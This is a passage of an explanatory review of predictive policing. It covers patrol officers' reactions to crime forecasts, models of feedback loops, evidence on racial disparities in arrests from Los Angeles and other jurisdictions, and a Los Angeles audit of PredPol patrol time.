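A crime forecast can prevent crime only if officers act on it. In Chicago, district commanders received a list of names and decided for themselves how to use it. Officers with a map of predicted areas have similar freedom, since no sergeant watches how they spend the time between calls. Researchers have studied their choices by riding in patrol cars, interviewing police staff and giving officers imaginary cases to decide. The ride-alongs are better evidence of what officers do than the interviews, which mostly reveal opinions, because an officer who has a low opinion of a forecast may still follow it.

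### A Philadelphia shift in 15-minute blocks

During the Philadelphia trial, Ratcliffe and colleagues sent eight observers on 101 shifts with the crews of the marked and unmarked cars, choosing the dates and districts at random. The observers recorded the crew's main activity in each 15-minute block of the eight-hour shift, such as being at the station, taking a break, driving inside or outside the predicted cells, talking with residents, or dealing with an incident.

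In the property phase, at least half of the observed crews spent a total of 3.5 hours out of eight in their patrol areas. In the violence phase the figure was 3.75 hours, based on only 22 shifts. Day crews reached the areas early, while evening crews did more of their patrolling there late in the shift. An ordinary crew would probably have spent less time in the areas, because these crews had almost no other duties and rode with an observer who was plainly interested in the cells.

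No observer rode with the officers who only heard about the cells at roll-call. Crime didn't fall in the cells in their districts, but that may be because their visits had no effect or because they made very few.

Staying inside a predicted cell was impractical. Each cell was 500 feet across, not much longer than the average Philadelphia block, and a car moving at 15 miles an hour crosses that distance in about 23 seconds. Many of the streets are one-way, so a crew that reached the end of the block had to loop through neighbouring streets to get back. The trial therefore also counted crime in the ring of cells around each predicted cell. Three predicted cells and their rings make up to 27 cells, so a crew that divided four hours evenly among them would have spent about nine minutes in each.

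Crews could have parked for longer, but they had instructions to patrol all three cells during the shift. They could choose the order and length of the visits.

The software varied its choices slightly to keep crews from getting bored, but two officers on an evening shift complained that roughly the same cells had come up three nights in a row. Nobody checked this against the maps.

### Forecasts that look wrong

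The observers also took notes on what the crews said. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher (2019), in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, sorted the notes by theme. They used *craft* to mean the knowledge and judgement that officers build up on the job. They didn't count how many officers held each view, so their analysis shows the range of opinions but not how common each was.

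Many complaints were about timing. One officer described a cell that came off the map shortly before a homicide there, and another cell that was added only after a robbery. The two evening officers said a homicide had happened one block outside their cell and the map had not changed afterwards. They seemed to expect more shootings nearby, because shootings can lead to retaliation. Research on near repeats in Philadelphia supports that expectation.

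The deliberate variation may have caused some of these complaints. It could take a cell off the map while the forecast risk there stayed the same, and an officer couldn't have told from the map whether the risk had fallen.

Crews also had little chance of seeing a forecast come true. In the control districts, the three cells and the rings around them had only about one property crime every six or seven shifts. A crew working five days a week would wait more than a week for one, and might be elsewhere when it happened. Ratcliffe and colleagues knew of no crew that came across the predicted kind of crime in progress. If a patrol deters a thief, the officers see the same quiet street they would have seen if no thief had been coming. A homicide one block outside the cell is much easier to notice and remember.

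Some officers rejected the whole idea of forecasting crime. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Others wanted to choose the cells themselves because, they said, street officers know where crime happens. They may be right, but nobody in Philadelphia tested officers' choices against the software's. The closest evidence comes from the silent tests, in which PredPol did better than police analysts but was not compared with patrol officers.

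The same officers were comfortable with the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same records. Ratcliffe and colleagues suggest that officers can interpret a map of past crime and decide for themselves where to go, but lose that choice when a forecast comes with a patrol order.

### Calls on the radio

Many crews were bothered by the calls they missed while patrolling the predicted cells. The department got no extra officers or cars for the trial, so each car sent to a cell left one fewer to answer calls. Crews could hear their colleagues' calls over the radio, and one observer wrote that the officers grew angrier with each call they couldn't attend. One officer with ten jobs waiting was sarcastic about being expected to patrol a cell. A supervisor struggling to find a car for the cells said that senior officers had promised cars and overtime, and that neither had arrived.

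The rules allowed crews to back up a colleague who asked for help, but not everyone understood this at first. Ratcliffe and colleagues explain the anger using Steve Herbert's 1998 account of police culture. Officers are supposed to go where their superiors send them, but also to protect one another and do their share of the work. Crews that stayed in their cells were following orders, but many felt they were letting their colleagues down.

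Departments can avoid this conflict by asking officers to visit predicted areas only when they have time, but the amount of patrol then depends on how busy the day is. Pittsburgh's officers patrolled between calls and still reached about four-fifths of their target, which suggests that officers will act on forecasts when the work doesn't compete with calls.

Patrolling the quiet cells had some benefits. One officer with several years in her district said they took her down streets she had never patrolled. Other crews had time to talk with residents, who sometimes told them about recent crimes. Crews also dealt with minor matters. One crew told a woman to stop begging outside a shop and recorded her identity card. Later that night, the same officers told a group of children playing in a dark street to go indoors because of the curfew, and the observer wrote that some people could see this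 as harassment. Patrolling any unfamiliar street would have brought the same benefits, even without an accurate forecast.

### Forecasts that look obvious

In Britain, officers often complained that they already knew what was in the forecasts. For *The 'uberization of policing'?* (2020), Sandhu and Fussey interviewed 40 members of four British police forces in 2017 and 2019. The head of one digital policing unit said forecasts of retail theft in shopping centres were obvious. A detective inspector who had tried a tool for domestic violence found it pointed her to people and places she already expected. Another officer, a specialist in domestic violence, felt disrespected by the idea that a machine could replace his expertise.

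A Los Angeles police captain told the sociologist Sarah Brayne that patrol officers typically respond to a forecast by saying they could have named the place themselves. Officers in Shreveport said much the same about their forecast map.

Several of the British officers also saw the forecasts as a summary of earlier police decisions, because officers decide whether to record an incident and how to label it. One pointed out that a model trained on stop-and-search records would pick out young Black men, because police stop them disproportionately.

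Sandhu and Fussey's interviews are better evidence of attitudes than of behaviour. Sandhu and Fussey found their interviewees through senior officers and personal referrals, and many of the interviewees worked in intelligence, data analysis or the development of the software. Some officers said they would switch the software off, and others said they would switch it on but rarely follow it, but the two researchers don't report seeing either happen.

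The same officer can easily complain that forecasts are obvious and also make the Philadelphia complaint that they are wrong. A forecast seems unnecessary when it matches the officer's experience and mistaken when it doesn't.

### An experiment with Dutch officers

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (*'Just like I thought'*, 2023) tested this kind of reaction directly. In May and June 2021, 124 Dutch police officers read descriptions of up to three crimes (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and had to help close off the area. For each crime, they saw a map with two places to go, one of them recommended by an imitation AI system. The system was modelled on one the Dutch police were developing and predicted escape routes, so the study did not test patrol forecasts, but officers faced a similar choice between advice and experience.

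The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place most would choose. In the cash machine case, the expected choice was near the motorway, because robbers tend to escape in fast cars. The system recommended either the expected place or the other one at random, and gave a short reason in some cases, also chosen at random. Officers then rated how much they trusted the advice, from 1 to 7.

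| Average trust in the advice (1 to 7) | Without a reason | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matched the usual police choice | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Advice went against it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Advice that matched officers' professional judgement scored about 0.4 points higher (p = 0.003), or roughly a third of a standard deviation. Giving a reason for the advice made no significant difference (estimated gain 0.13 points, 95% interval −0.13 to 0.40). Reasons may have helped a little when the advice was surprising, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

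Officers gave even surprising advice without a reason a trust score of 4.73, above the midpoint of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far in concluding that officers trust AI only when it confirms what they think. The link between trust and action was also weak. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%. If 70% of officers followed surprising advice, a gain of 0.4 points in trust would increase the share to only about 72%. Advice that matches officers' own views might also affect what they do in ways that don't depend on trust, but the main results don't include the share who followed each kind of advice.

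Another group of officers received no recommendation, and Selten and colleagues left this group out of the analysis because it wasn't needed to test the planned hypotheses. But comparing it with the other groups would show how many officers changed their choice because of the advice, which is what a police chief would most want to know.

Officers may respond to explanations differently from the public. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, a 2025 paper reporting two experiments, found that explaining a recommendation raised citizens' trust in it. Explanations may matter more to the public because they have little experience of their own to weigh against police advice.

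### Knowing a hot spot and going there

These reactions leave forecasting software little room to improve on what police already do. Officers learn nothing from a forecast that confirms what they know, and they are less likely to act on one that surprises them. The software's squares in Maidstone would have prevented an estimated three more crimes than the analyst's, but that estimate assumes officers went to all the squares. If they skipped two-thirds of the squares where the software and the analyst disagreed, the gain would be about one crime.

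But a forecast that tells officers nothing new may still get them to visit places they would otherwise neglect. A British chief inspector told Sandhu and Fussey that officers like to drive on fast main roads towards the city centre, and so miss the hot spots on side roads. In Bogotá, the worst streets received much less than their share of patrol time, although local officers presumably knew which streets were bad.

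If the problem is getting officers to go to places they already know, ordering them to go matters more than the software's extra accuracy. A chief could base that order on a free map of last year's crime. In Montevideo, trained officers spent more time in their assigned areas without any change to the map.

### Staff who change the forecast on the way

In many European forces, analysts assess forecasts before patrols see them, and some analysts change them.

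In the Netherlands, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva spent 31 months observing the police as they introduced a crime-forecasting algorithm. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022) describes intelligence officers whose job was to explain the forecasts to police managers. At first these officers passed the forecasts on unchanged. Later they added their own interpretations, because managers wanted reasons and nobody could say why the algorithm had picked a place. Eventually they replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgement, and managers had no way to tell how much of the advice came from the software.

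The intelligence officers may have improved the forecasts by removing obvious false alarms, or made them worse. Either way, measuring the software's accuracy would not show how accurate the advice to managers was. Comparing crime before and after the software's introduction would also partly test the officers' judgment.

Egbert and Leese did three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland for *Criminal Futures* (2021) and found a similar dependence on intermediaries. They argue that a forecast affects police work only after people in several departments have each turned it into something the next department can use. A 2024 study, *Algorithmic crime prevention. From abstract police to precision policing*, followed one German state's forecasts from an analysis unit at the state criminal police office to analysts in three police districts, and then to officers in local stations. The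 researchers conducted 47 interviews and spent about 75 hours in the field over 12 months.

At each handover, someone can drop the forecast, delay it or add local knowledge. The handover can also make the forecast more credible. In Baden-Württemberg, an operator had to accept each burglary alert, and local officers then patrolled the area much more than usual. This was a far stronger response than the scepticism of British and American officers would suggest. The alerts were also much rarer than Philadelphia's daily forecasts.

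### Arriving without instructions

The forecasts identify areas to patrol but don't specify what officers should do there. In Philadelphia, crews received two short training videos and instructions to patrol these areas and answer calls inside them. Some used the time to talk with residents, while others enforced minor rules. Los Angeles and Shreveport also left tactics to officers or local commanders.

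The lack of instructions is related to the lack of reasons given for a forecast. HunchLab might score a cell highly because of several recent thefts from cars, or because it has many vacant homes and is near a bus stop. An officer who knew about the thefts could watch parked cars, and one who knew about the vacant homes could report the unsecured ones, but a map that shows only a square gives neither reason. Selten and colleagues tested whether a reason makes officers trust a recommendation more, but not whether it also helps them choose what to do when they arrive.

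A chief inspector in Sandhu and Fussey's study was working on a phone app that would alert officers as they neared a hot spot, tell them about it and suggest a task, such as 20 minutes of foot patrol. He compared it to how Uber's app directs drivers. Pittsburgh's police took a simpler approach, telling officers how long to stay in a hot spot and encouraging them to talk with residents.

### Supervisors and tracking

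Officers are more likely to visit predicted areas if their supervisors expect it. Ratcliffe and colleagues described the Philadelphia department as tolerant of the trial but not enthusiastic, with doubtful support from middle managers. Some senior officers had "research fatigue" after several earlier experiments. A 2021 comparison by Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels, cited by Selten and colleagues, found that Dutch officers treated a forecasting system as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from its recommendations. The systems were similar, so the difference probably came from how each organisation gave orders.

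Supervisors can enforce a patrol order by tracking the car. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Ferguson said that one early forecasting tool could also record and report how long officers spent in each target area. This lets supervisors check whether officers followed the forecast, and officers know they are being checked.

Brayne studied this reaction in Los Angeles as part of broader research on the police department's use of data, including forecasting. According to Social Media Collective's *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), she spent more than two and a half years on fieldwork with the department, which included riding in patrol cars. She interviewed and observed 75 officers and civilian employees. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, some officers resisted being monitored by switching off the devices that reported their cars' locations.

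In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Brayne and Christin compared police officers with staff in criminal courts, who use algorithms to assess defendants. Both groups feared that the algorithms would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by dragging their feet and obscuring the data the systems relied on. Brayne and Christin argue that such systems move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than removing it. The Dutch intelligence officers are a good example, since they ended up making decisions that looked to outsiders like the software's.

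This resistance also affects research on whether patrols work. If officers patrol a predicted area with their trackers off, the records will undercount patrol time, and each recorded minute will seem to prevent more crime than it did. If they log visits they never made, each recorded minute will seem to prevent less. The Los Angeles regression relied on officers' own entries of time spent in the boxes, so it was exposed to both errors. An intention-to-treat comparison avoids them because it doesn't use patrol records.

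Some managers would rather reward officers for following forecasts. The British chief inspector and a software developer both expected resistance, and suggested giving officers points for reaching a hot spot and more points for completing a task there, such as checking on a shop with a history of robberies. The force would publish the scores, and senior officers would praise the top scorers. But some officers planned to switch the app on and ignore it, and it's hard to measure whether an officer is paying attention by counting arrivals and completed tasks.

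Sandhu and Fussey point out that British data protection law requires meaningful human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and an officer who automatically followed every prompt might not provide it. The requirement protects individuals, so it probably matters more for lists of people than for patrol maps.

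## Effects on arrests, racial disparity and residents

Critics worry that forecasts send police back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, many of them Black, Latino or poor, and that the extra patrols lead to arrests that would not have happened elsewhere. Researchers have mostly studied this repeated patrolling in simulations. The best evidence on arrests comes from the Los Angeles trial and a natural experiment in another American jurisdiction.

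### How a forecast can confirm itself

Police records combine crimes that victims report with crimes that officers discover, such as drug possession. If police patrol one neighbourhood more than another, they will discover and record more crime there even if both have the same amount. A model that uses those records will recommend more patrols in the same neighbourhood, which will add more records.

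Suppose that two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 100 crimes a month. Because of past patrols, the police have recorded 30 crimes in North and 20 in South. They have ten cars, and the officers in each car find two unreported crimes a month wherever they patrol. If the chief divides the cars in proportion to the records, officers in six cars find 12 crimes in North and officers in four cars find 8 in South. The totals become 42 and 28, so North still has 60% of the recorded crime. If the chief keeps dividing the cars this way, North's share will still be 60% next year, and the police won't be able to tell from the records that the two neighbourhoods have equal crime.

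If the chief instead sends all ten cars to the neighbourhood with the most recorded crime, the gap widens. North gains 20 records a month and South gains none. After a year, North has 270 recorded crimes and South has 20.

Victims' reports weaken this loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol car is nearby. The table shows what happens if residents of each neighbourhood also report 30 crimes a month.

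| North's share of recorded crime after a year | Discovered crimes only | Discovered and reported crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars divided in proportion to the records | 60% | 51% |
| All cars sent to the top neighbourhood | 93% | 62% |

When police send every car to the top neighbourhood, victims' reports make the records much less distorted, but North still gets all the cars. Forecasting software usually works more like this than like the proportional rule, because it flags only a fixed number of top-scoring cells. A small lead in the records may be enough to keep a cell flagged.

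The example leaves out deterrence. If a patrol prevents a burglary that the victim would have reported, North's recorded crime falls and the forecast may move elsewhere. For each type of crime, whether patrols raise or lower an area's later forecasts depends on whether they add more records than they prevent.

### Ensign's urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the loop mathematically. In their model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods. An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood, and the starting number of each colour matches the past records. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

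If the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, each one's share of the balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting numbers, rather than moving towards 50%. If North starts with 30 balls and South with 20, North's final share would usually be between 46% and 73%.

The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the officer eventually spends practically every day in the second. But by a rough calculation, if the two neighbourhoods started with equal records, the police would have to record billions of crimes before the second received 90% of the visits. If records dropped out after about a year, as they do in PredPol, reaching 90% would still take roughly two decades. Larger differences in crime rates would produce the same result much sooner.

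Ensign and colleagues then added crimes reported by residents. Let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the crime rates in neighbourhoods A and B, and let $w$ be the weight of discovered crimes in the data, so that reported crimes have weight $1 - w$. The long-run share of visits to A, $x$, then solves

$$x = \frac{\lambda_A\,[1 - w(1-x)]}{\lambda_A\,[1 - w(1-x)] + \lambda_B\,[1 - wx]}$$

If $w = 0$, A's share of visits equals its share of crime, as it should. If $w = 1$, the neighbourhood with more crime gets every visit. Ensign and colleagues based their simulations on estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Of the two areas with the most police records, the one with more records had 56.7% of their combined drug crime. When the simulation used only discovered crimes, that area ended up with all the patrols. When the two kinds of record are weighted equally, the formula gives it about 60%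 of patrols, slightly more than its share of crime.

Ensign and colleagues stress that including reported crimes doesn't remove the error completely. When they simulated PredPol's own model instead of the urn, its allocation of patrols still varied widely between runs. They proposed leaving some of the crimes police discover out of the software's data. If police go to a neighbourhood 90% of the time, 90% of the crimes they discover there would be left out. In simulations this brought the split of patrols close to the true split of crime. A police force could do this without changing the software, as long as its records showed whether an officer discovered each crime or a resident reported it.

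The model assumes that officers find crime in proportion to its true rate, that residents report it in the same proportion, and that patrols don't prevent any crime. All three assumptions are doubtful in a real city.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland estimates come from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which made the feedback argument widely known. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime from 2010 and 2011. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population based on census data.

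According to the American Mathematical Society, police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents about twice as often as white residents, and residents of other races one and a half times as often as white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in all three groups. This disparity came from the existing records. When Lum and Isaac's simulation also assumed that police would find extra crime in the targeted places, the algorithm sent them back there more and more often.

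PredPol objected that it doesn't forecast drug crime. Its representative, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company leaves out drug data because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). This is a good answer to the specific result, but in giving it PredPol also concedes the general point that a forecast can be biased if its input depends heavily on officers' choices.

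Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered a rare independent measure to compare with police records. She argued that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same data. She also defended the assumption that drug crime happens near users' homes, noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors. The Oakland study therefore shows how biased records can distort a forecast, but not how large the distortion would be for burglary or car theft, which victims usually report.

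### Bias in what victims report

Victims' reports can also skew a forecast, because people in some neighbourhoods call the police less often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues that used survey data on victims in Bogotá. It generated artificial crimes, then removed some according to how often victims in each district reported crime. Districts where people reported less crime had fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate. Residents of those districts lose protection, whereas residents in Oakland would have had too many police.

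How officers record incidents matters too. Semsar and colleagues summarise a test in which Brantingham, a founder of PredPol, altered crime records to imitate biased officers. Inflating the number of crimes by 10% noticeably changed the model's parameters, whereas omitting crimes did so only when a substantial share was left out.

### A simulation of Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues compared forecasting software with ordinary hot spots maps, which most simulations of such software don't do. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore from 1 January 2019, using PredPol's aftershock model and two heat maps of past crime, one based on the last month of records and the other on a year of records. They ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes (all types or only aggravated assault) and whether the data included victims' reports as well as officers' discoveries. One officer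 in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and two had a 75% chance. Semsar and colleagues defined accuracy as the share of crimes that officers detected.

Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios. Semsar and colleagues used two measures of racial fairness. The first was the gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their average share of police, and the second was the gap in their share of police relative to their share of crime. PredPol had the smallest gap in five scenarios on the first measure and in six on the second. The one-year map usually had the largest gap.

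PredPol's results worsened over time. Police became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight scenarios with PredPol, six with the one-month map and three with the one-year map. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six scenarios. A police chief might choose PredPol based on its average results, but might reasonably prefer the free one-year map when planning for several years.

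The direction of the bias depended on the type of crime. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white neighbourhoods, such as Canton and Mount Vernon, when it used records of all crimes. This may be because thefts are common in busy commercial areas, though the simulation didn't test that.

The study treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes. If officers had over-recorded crime in Black neighbourhoods for years, the simulation would count the extra records as real crime, and patrols there would look fair. The simulation also assumes that people report 40% of crimes in every neighbourhood and that patrols never prevent crime. The study gives useful evidence that ordinary hot spots maps can also produce feedback loops, but weak evidence on how fair either method would be in Baltimore.

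### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The Los Angeles trial randomly assigned patrol maps from the software on some days and from an analyst on others, so actual arrests under the two can be compared. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, counted arrests of Black, Latino and white people on both kinds of day. The table adds up their figures for the three police divisions. North Hollywood had more analyst days than software days, so its software-day arrests are scaled up to match.

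| People arrested | Whole divisions, analyst days | Whole divisions, software days | Analyst's boxes | Software's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,245 (41%) | 2,164 (41%) | 82 (49%) | 182 (56%) |
| Latino | 2,470 (45%) | 2,447 (46%) | 67 (40%) | 112 (34%) |
| White | 755 (14%) | 714 (13%) | 20 (12%) | 32 (10%) |

Across whole divisions, the racial shares of arrests were almost the same on both kinds of day, and the total number of arrests hardly changed. Inside the boxes, the shares differed more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40).

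In Southwest, arrests of white people fell from 110 on analyst days to 73 on software days, while arrests of Black people fell only from 1,887 to 1,818. This difference disappears when the divisions are combined. A test on Southwest alone gives a p-value of about 0.05, but with three divisions to compare, the difference may well be due to chance.

A more basic problem is that the comparison can't show whether the arrests were fair. Analysts and the software both relied on police records, so both maps could have led to the same unfair pattern. If police arrest Black residents too often on analyst days and equally often on software days, the trial will show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can only tell whether the software made existing patterns worse.

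Even that test is weak, since the boxes accounted for only about 6% of arrests on software days. The software's boxes had 157 more arrests than the analysts' boxes. If all 157 had been of Black people, the Black share of arrests across the three divisions would have risen by less than two percentage points, about the margin of error.

Police made nearly twice as many arrests in the software's boxes as in the analysts'. But the two maps covered different places, and the software picked ones with more crime, so the difference doesn't show that the software's map doubled arrests in any given place. A better test would count arrests in the software's boxes on days when officers had the analysts' map, which Brantingham and colleagues didn't report. Mohler and colleagues did this for crime in Southwest.

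The study divided arrests by crimes in the boxes and found similar or lower rates for the software. Its crime counts look far too high, because they imply about 14 crimes a day in the software's 20 boxes. That is more than half the daily total for an average Los Angeles division, yet only about 4% of the target crimes fell in those boxes. The counts may cover a longer period than the arrests, so the rates are hard to interpret.

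### A change in PredPol's settings

The most detailed evidence on what happens to residents of predicted areas comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), which studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. The economist Ranae Jabri promised not to name the jurisdiction, but it has just over a million residents and about 2,000 police staff, which makes it much too small to be Los Angeles. Each day shift, the software flagged 24 boxes per police district, and officers went there when they had time between calls.

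On 20 November 2019, the force added home and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol forecast. Officers began to receive a new set of boxes, but the software kept calculating the old set in the background. After that date, Jabri could therefore see which boxes officers would have received under the old settings. She compared crime in old-list boxes when officers received them with crime in old-list boxes when they didn't:

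$$Y_{it} = \beta\,\text{Delivered}_{it} + \delta\,\text{Old}_{it} + \xi\,\text{New}_{it} + \text{controls}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the number of crimes in box $i$ on shift $t$. $\text{Old}$ is 1 if the box was on the old list, whether or not officers saw it, and $\text{Delivered}$ is 1 if they did. $\text{New}$ is 1 if officers received the box under the new settings. The controls include each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and changes over time in each district. $\beta$ is the effect of sending the box to officers. This design is a natural experiment if the date of the change was unrelated to crime trends, as a police official told Jabri.

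Serious property and violent crime fell by about 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes that officers received, or about 31% of the average of 9.3, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 62%. Across each box and the eight around it, crime fell by 4.8 incidents, or 19%, so it doesn't appear to have moved to nearby areas. By a rough calculation, a district with 24 boxes a day would have about 25 fewer serious crimes a year.

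The true effect is probably smaller than 31%, since the estimate is only just significant and is about twice the average for hot spots policing. As a check, Jabri used a neural network to estimate each box's risk score and compared boxes just above and below the cutoff. This gave a 64% reduction, which is hard to believe. The method requires the network to reproduce PredPol's choices perfectly, but it matched about 92% of them, and the analysis leaves out the boxes the network got wrong.

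### Who police arrested there

Jabri also asked whether the boxes changed arrests by the same proportion for each race. For each one, she divided the change in arrests due to the boxes by the number of arrests that would have happened without them. If arrests of white people fall by half and arrests of Black people stay the same, the racial disparity grows.

Arrests of white people for robbery and aggravated assault fell significantly, while arrests of Black people for these crimes changed little. The difference between the two groups had a p-value of 0.085 in the boxes, and 0.019 with the surrounding boxes included. For burglary and vehicle theft, arrests of both groups seemed to fall, and Jabri found no clear difference between them.

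Traffic incidents followed a different pattern. Recorded incidents rose by about 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 1.7, and arrests of Black people in those incidents seemed to increase. Neither increase was quite statistically significant at the usual level, but the difference between arrests of Black and white people was. Critics would expect a disparity here because officers have a lot of discretion over whom to stop in traffic.

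The arrest results are less certain than the crime results. Jabri tested several types of crime, two sizes of area and more than one racial comparison, so chance could explain some of the significant differences. The force didn't track its cars, so nobody knows how long officers spent in the boxes. Because of problems in the arrest data, she used the time and place of the incident instead of those of the arrest. She planned to repeat the study in other cities, which would show whether the pattern is general.

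Her results also allow a partial test of the feedback argument. Calls about gunfire rose by about 0.6 for every 1,000 boxes, more than doubling the average. PredPol used those calls in its forecasts, so the patrols added records that could bring officers back to the same box. But the patrols also reduced robberies, assaults and thefts, which PredPol also used, by a larger number. In this jurisdiction, patrols therefore probably lowered the total recorded crime that PredPol used, rather than creating a runaway feedback loop. Traffic incidents would have raised this total, but the force did not feed them into PredPol.

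### Which neighbourhoods PredPol flagged

In 2020 journalists downloaded millions of PredPol's forecasts from an unsecured website. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), a joint investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo, reported that neighbourhoods with few forecasts tended to be whiter and better off.

The Markup (2021), which published its methods separately, analysed 5.9 million forecasts made for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021, and compared them with census data for areas of 600 to 3,000 people. In each city or county, it looked at the 5% of areas with the most forecasts.

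| Group | Places where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted areas than overall |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 of 38 |

The pattern for white residents is clear, but 21 of 38 for Latino residents is only slightly more than half. Overall, the correlations between the number of forecasts and the make-up of an area were weak, with medians of 0.16 for Black residents and 0.27 for low-income households. Some places had extreme numbers, such as Jacksonville, Texas, where PredPol issued 12,187 forecasts in less than two years for an area with 1,810 residents, most of them Black or Latino. The company said the police there had misused the software for part of that time by setting too many daily shifts.

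The areas The Markup used are much larger than a PredPol box, so it examined smaller census blocks in 135 areas whose population had changed little since 2010. In 89 of those areas, most forecasts fell on blocks with more Black and Latino residents than the surrounding area.

The Markup compared forecasts with who lived in an area, but not with how much crime they suffered. Poor neighbourhoods often have more burglary and robbery, so an accurate forecast could produce the pattern it found. A 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that the company's software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The study also proposed a version that would reduce the gap but be somewhat less accurate. PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company didn't adopt it because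 it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. PredPol also didn't send the study to its police customers.

Whether extra forecasts benefit or harm a neighbourhood depends largely on what officers do there. The Markup filed more than 100 public records requests and got arrest data from 11 police agencies. These agencies made arrests in predicted areas at about the same rate on days with and without a forecast. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, or visited the areas without arresting anyone. The Markup couldn't tell which, because only one department supplied more than a few days of data on officers' visits, and even those records were sparse.

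### What residents experienced

Most stops, searches and warnings don't end in arrest, so arrest figures miss most of residents' contact with police. Brantingham and colleagues had no data on these encounters for the Los Angeles trial. They thought it unlikely that stops had risen while arrests stayed the same, but they couldn't check this. Jabri counted arrests and traffic incidents but not stops or complaints.

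The trials in Los Angeles, Shreveport, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh included no survey of residents about trust, fear of crime or whether police treated them fairly. Shreveport's evidence on community relations came from officers, and Philadelphia's from observers riding in police cars. A trial may have made some residents feel safer and others feel watched even if it found less crime and no more arrests.

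Studies of other kinds of policing suggest that the effects on residents can be serious. A 2019 study cited by The Markup found that New York's Operation Impact, which sent many extra police to hot spots, lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. Another 2019 study found that boys whom police stopped more often were more likely to report delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later. Neither study tested forecasting software. Operation Impact was also far more intensive than a ten-minute visit between calls, so its results are better read as a warning about aggressive enforcement in predicted areas than as an estimate of the software's effects.

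Interviews can show how people understand the software, but not how it changes their lives. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) reports interviews with people in Chicago about a crime forecasting model whose own developers had used it to show that police enforced the law unevenly between neighbourhoods. Interviewees disagreed about what evidence of bias meant and what should follow from it. Correcting the model is one possible response to biased forecasts, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the patrols themselves.

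At the National Academies workshop in 2024, Nancy La Vigne, then director of the National Institute of Justice, said that forecasts had too often led to over-policing, which harmed people of color. Her agency had paid for some of the early work on the software. She argued that police would keep using data to decide where to patrol even if they gave up algorithms, and that they needed clearer guidance on what to do when they arrived.

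## What official reviews found and why agencies kept or dropped the software

Most police officers who received forecasts did so outside any trial, with no control group and no researcher observing them. The main evidence about this routine use comes from audits and from decisions to renew or end contracts. These sources are weak evidence of the effect on crime, but they show how much patrol the forecasts produced and what buyers thought they were getting.

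### What Los Angeles patrol records showed

In August 2018, the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, asked its inspector general to review PredPol and a second programme, Operation LASER, which targeted gun violence. For the resulting report, *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the inspector general's staff read the programmes' instructions, visited eight police areas, searched the database of people LASER had listed, and compared patrol time with recorded crime for 2017 and 2018.

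By then all 21 of the city's police areas could use PredPol, though only for car theft and theft from cars. The department recorded how long officers spent in the boxes both through codes they entered on arriving and leaving and through location devices in their cars. The two records differed widely. In the Devonshire area, the codes added up to 3,877 hours in a year and the device records to 901. In Harbor, the totals were 9 hours from the codes and 373 from the devices.

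For January 2019, the inspector general examined every visit that the devices had recorded.

| Length of visit to a PredPol box | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
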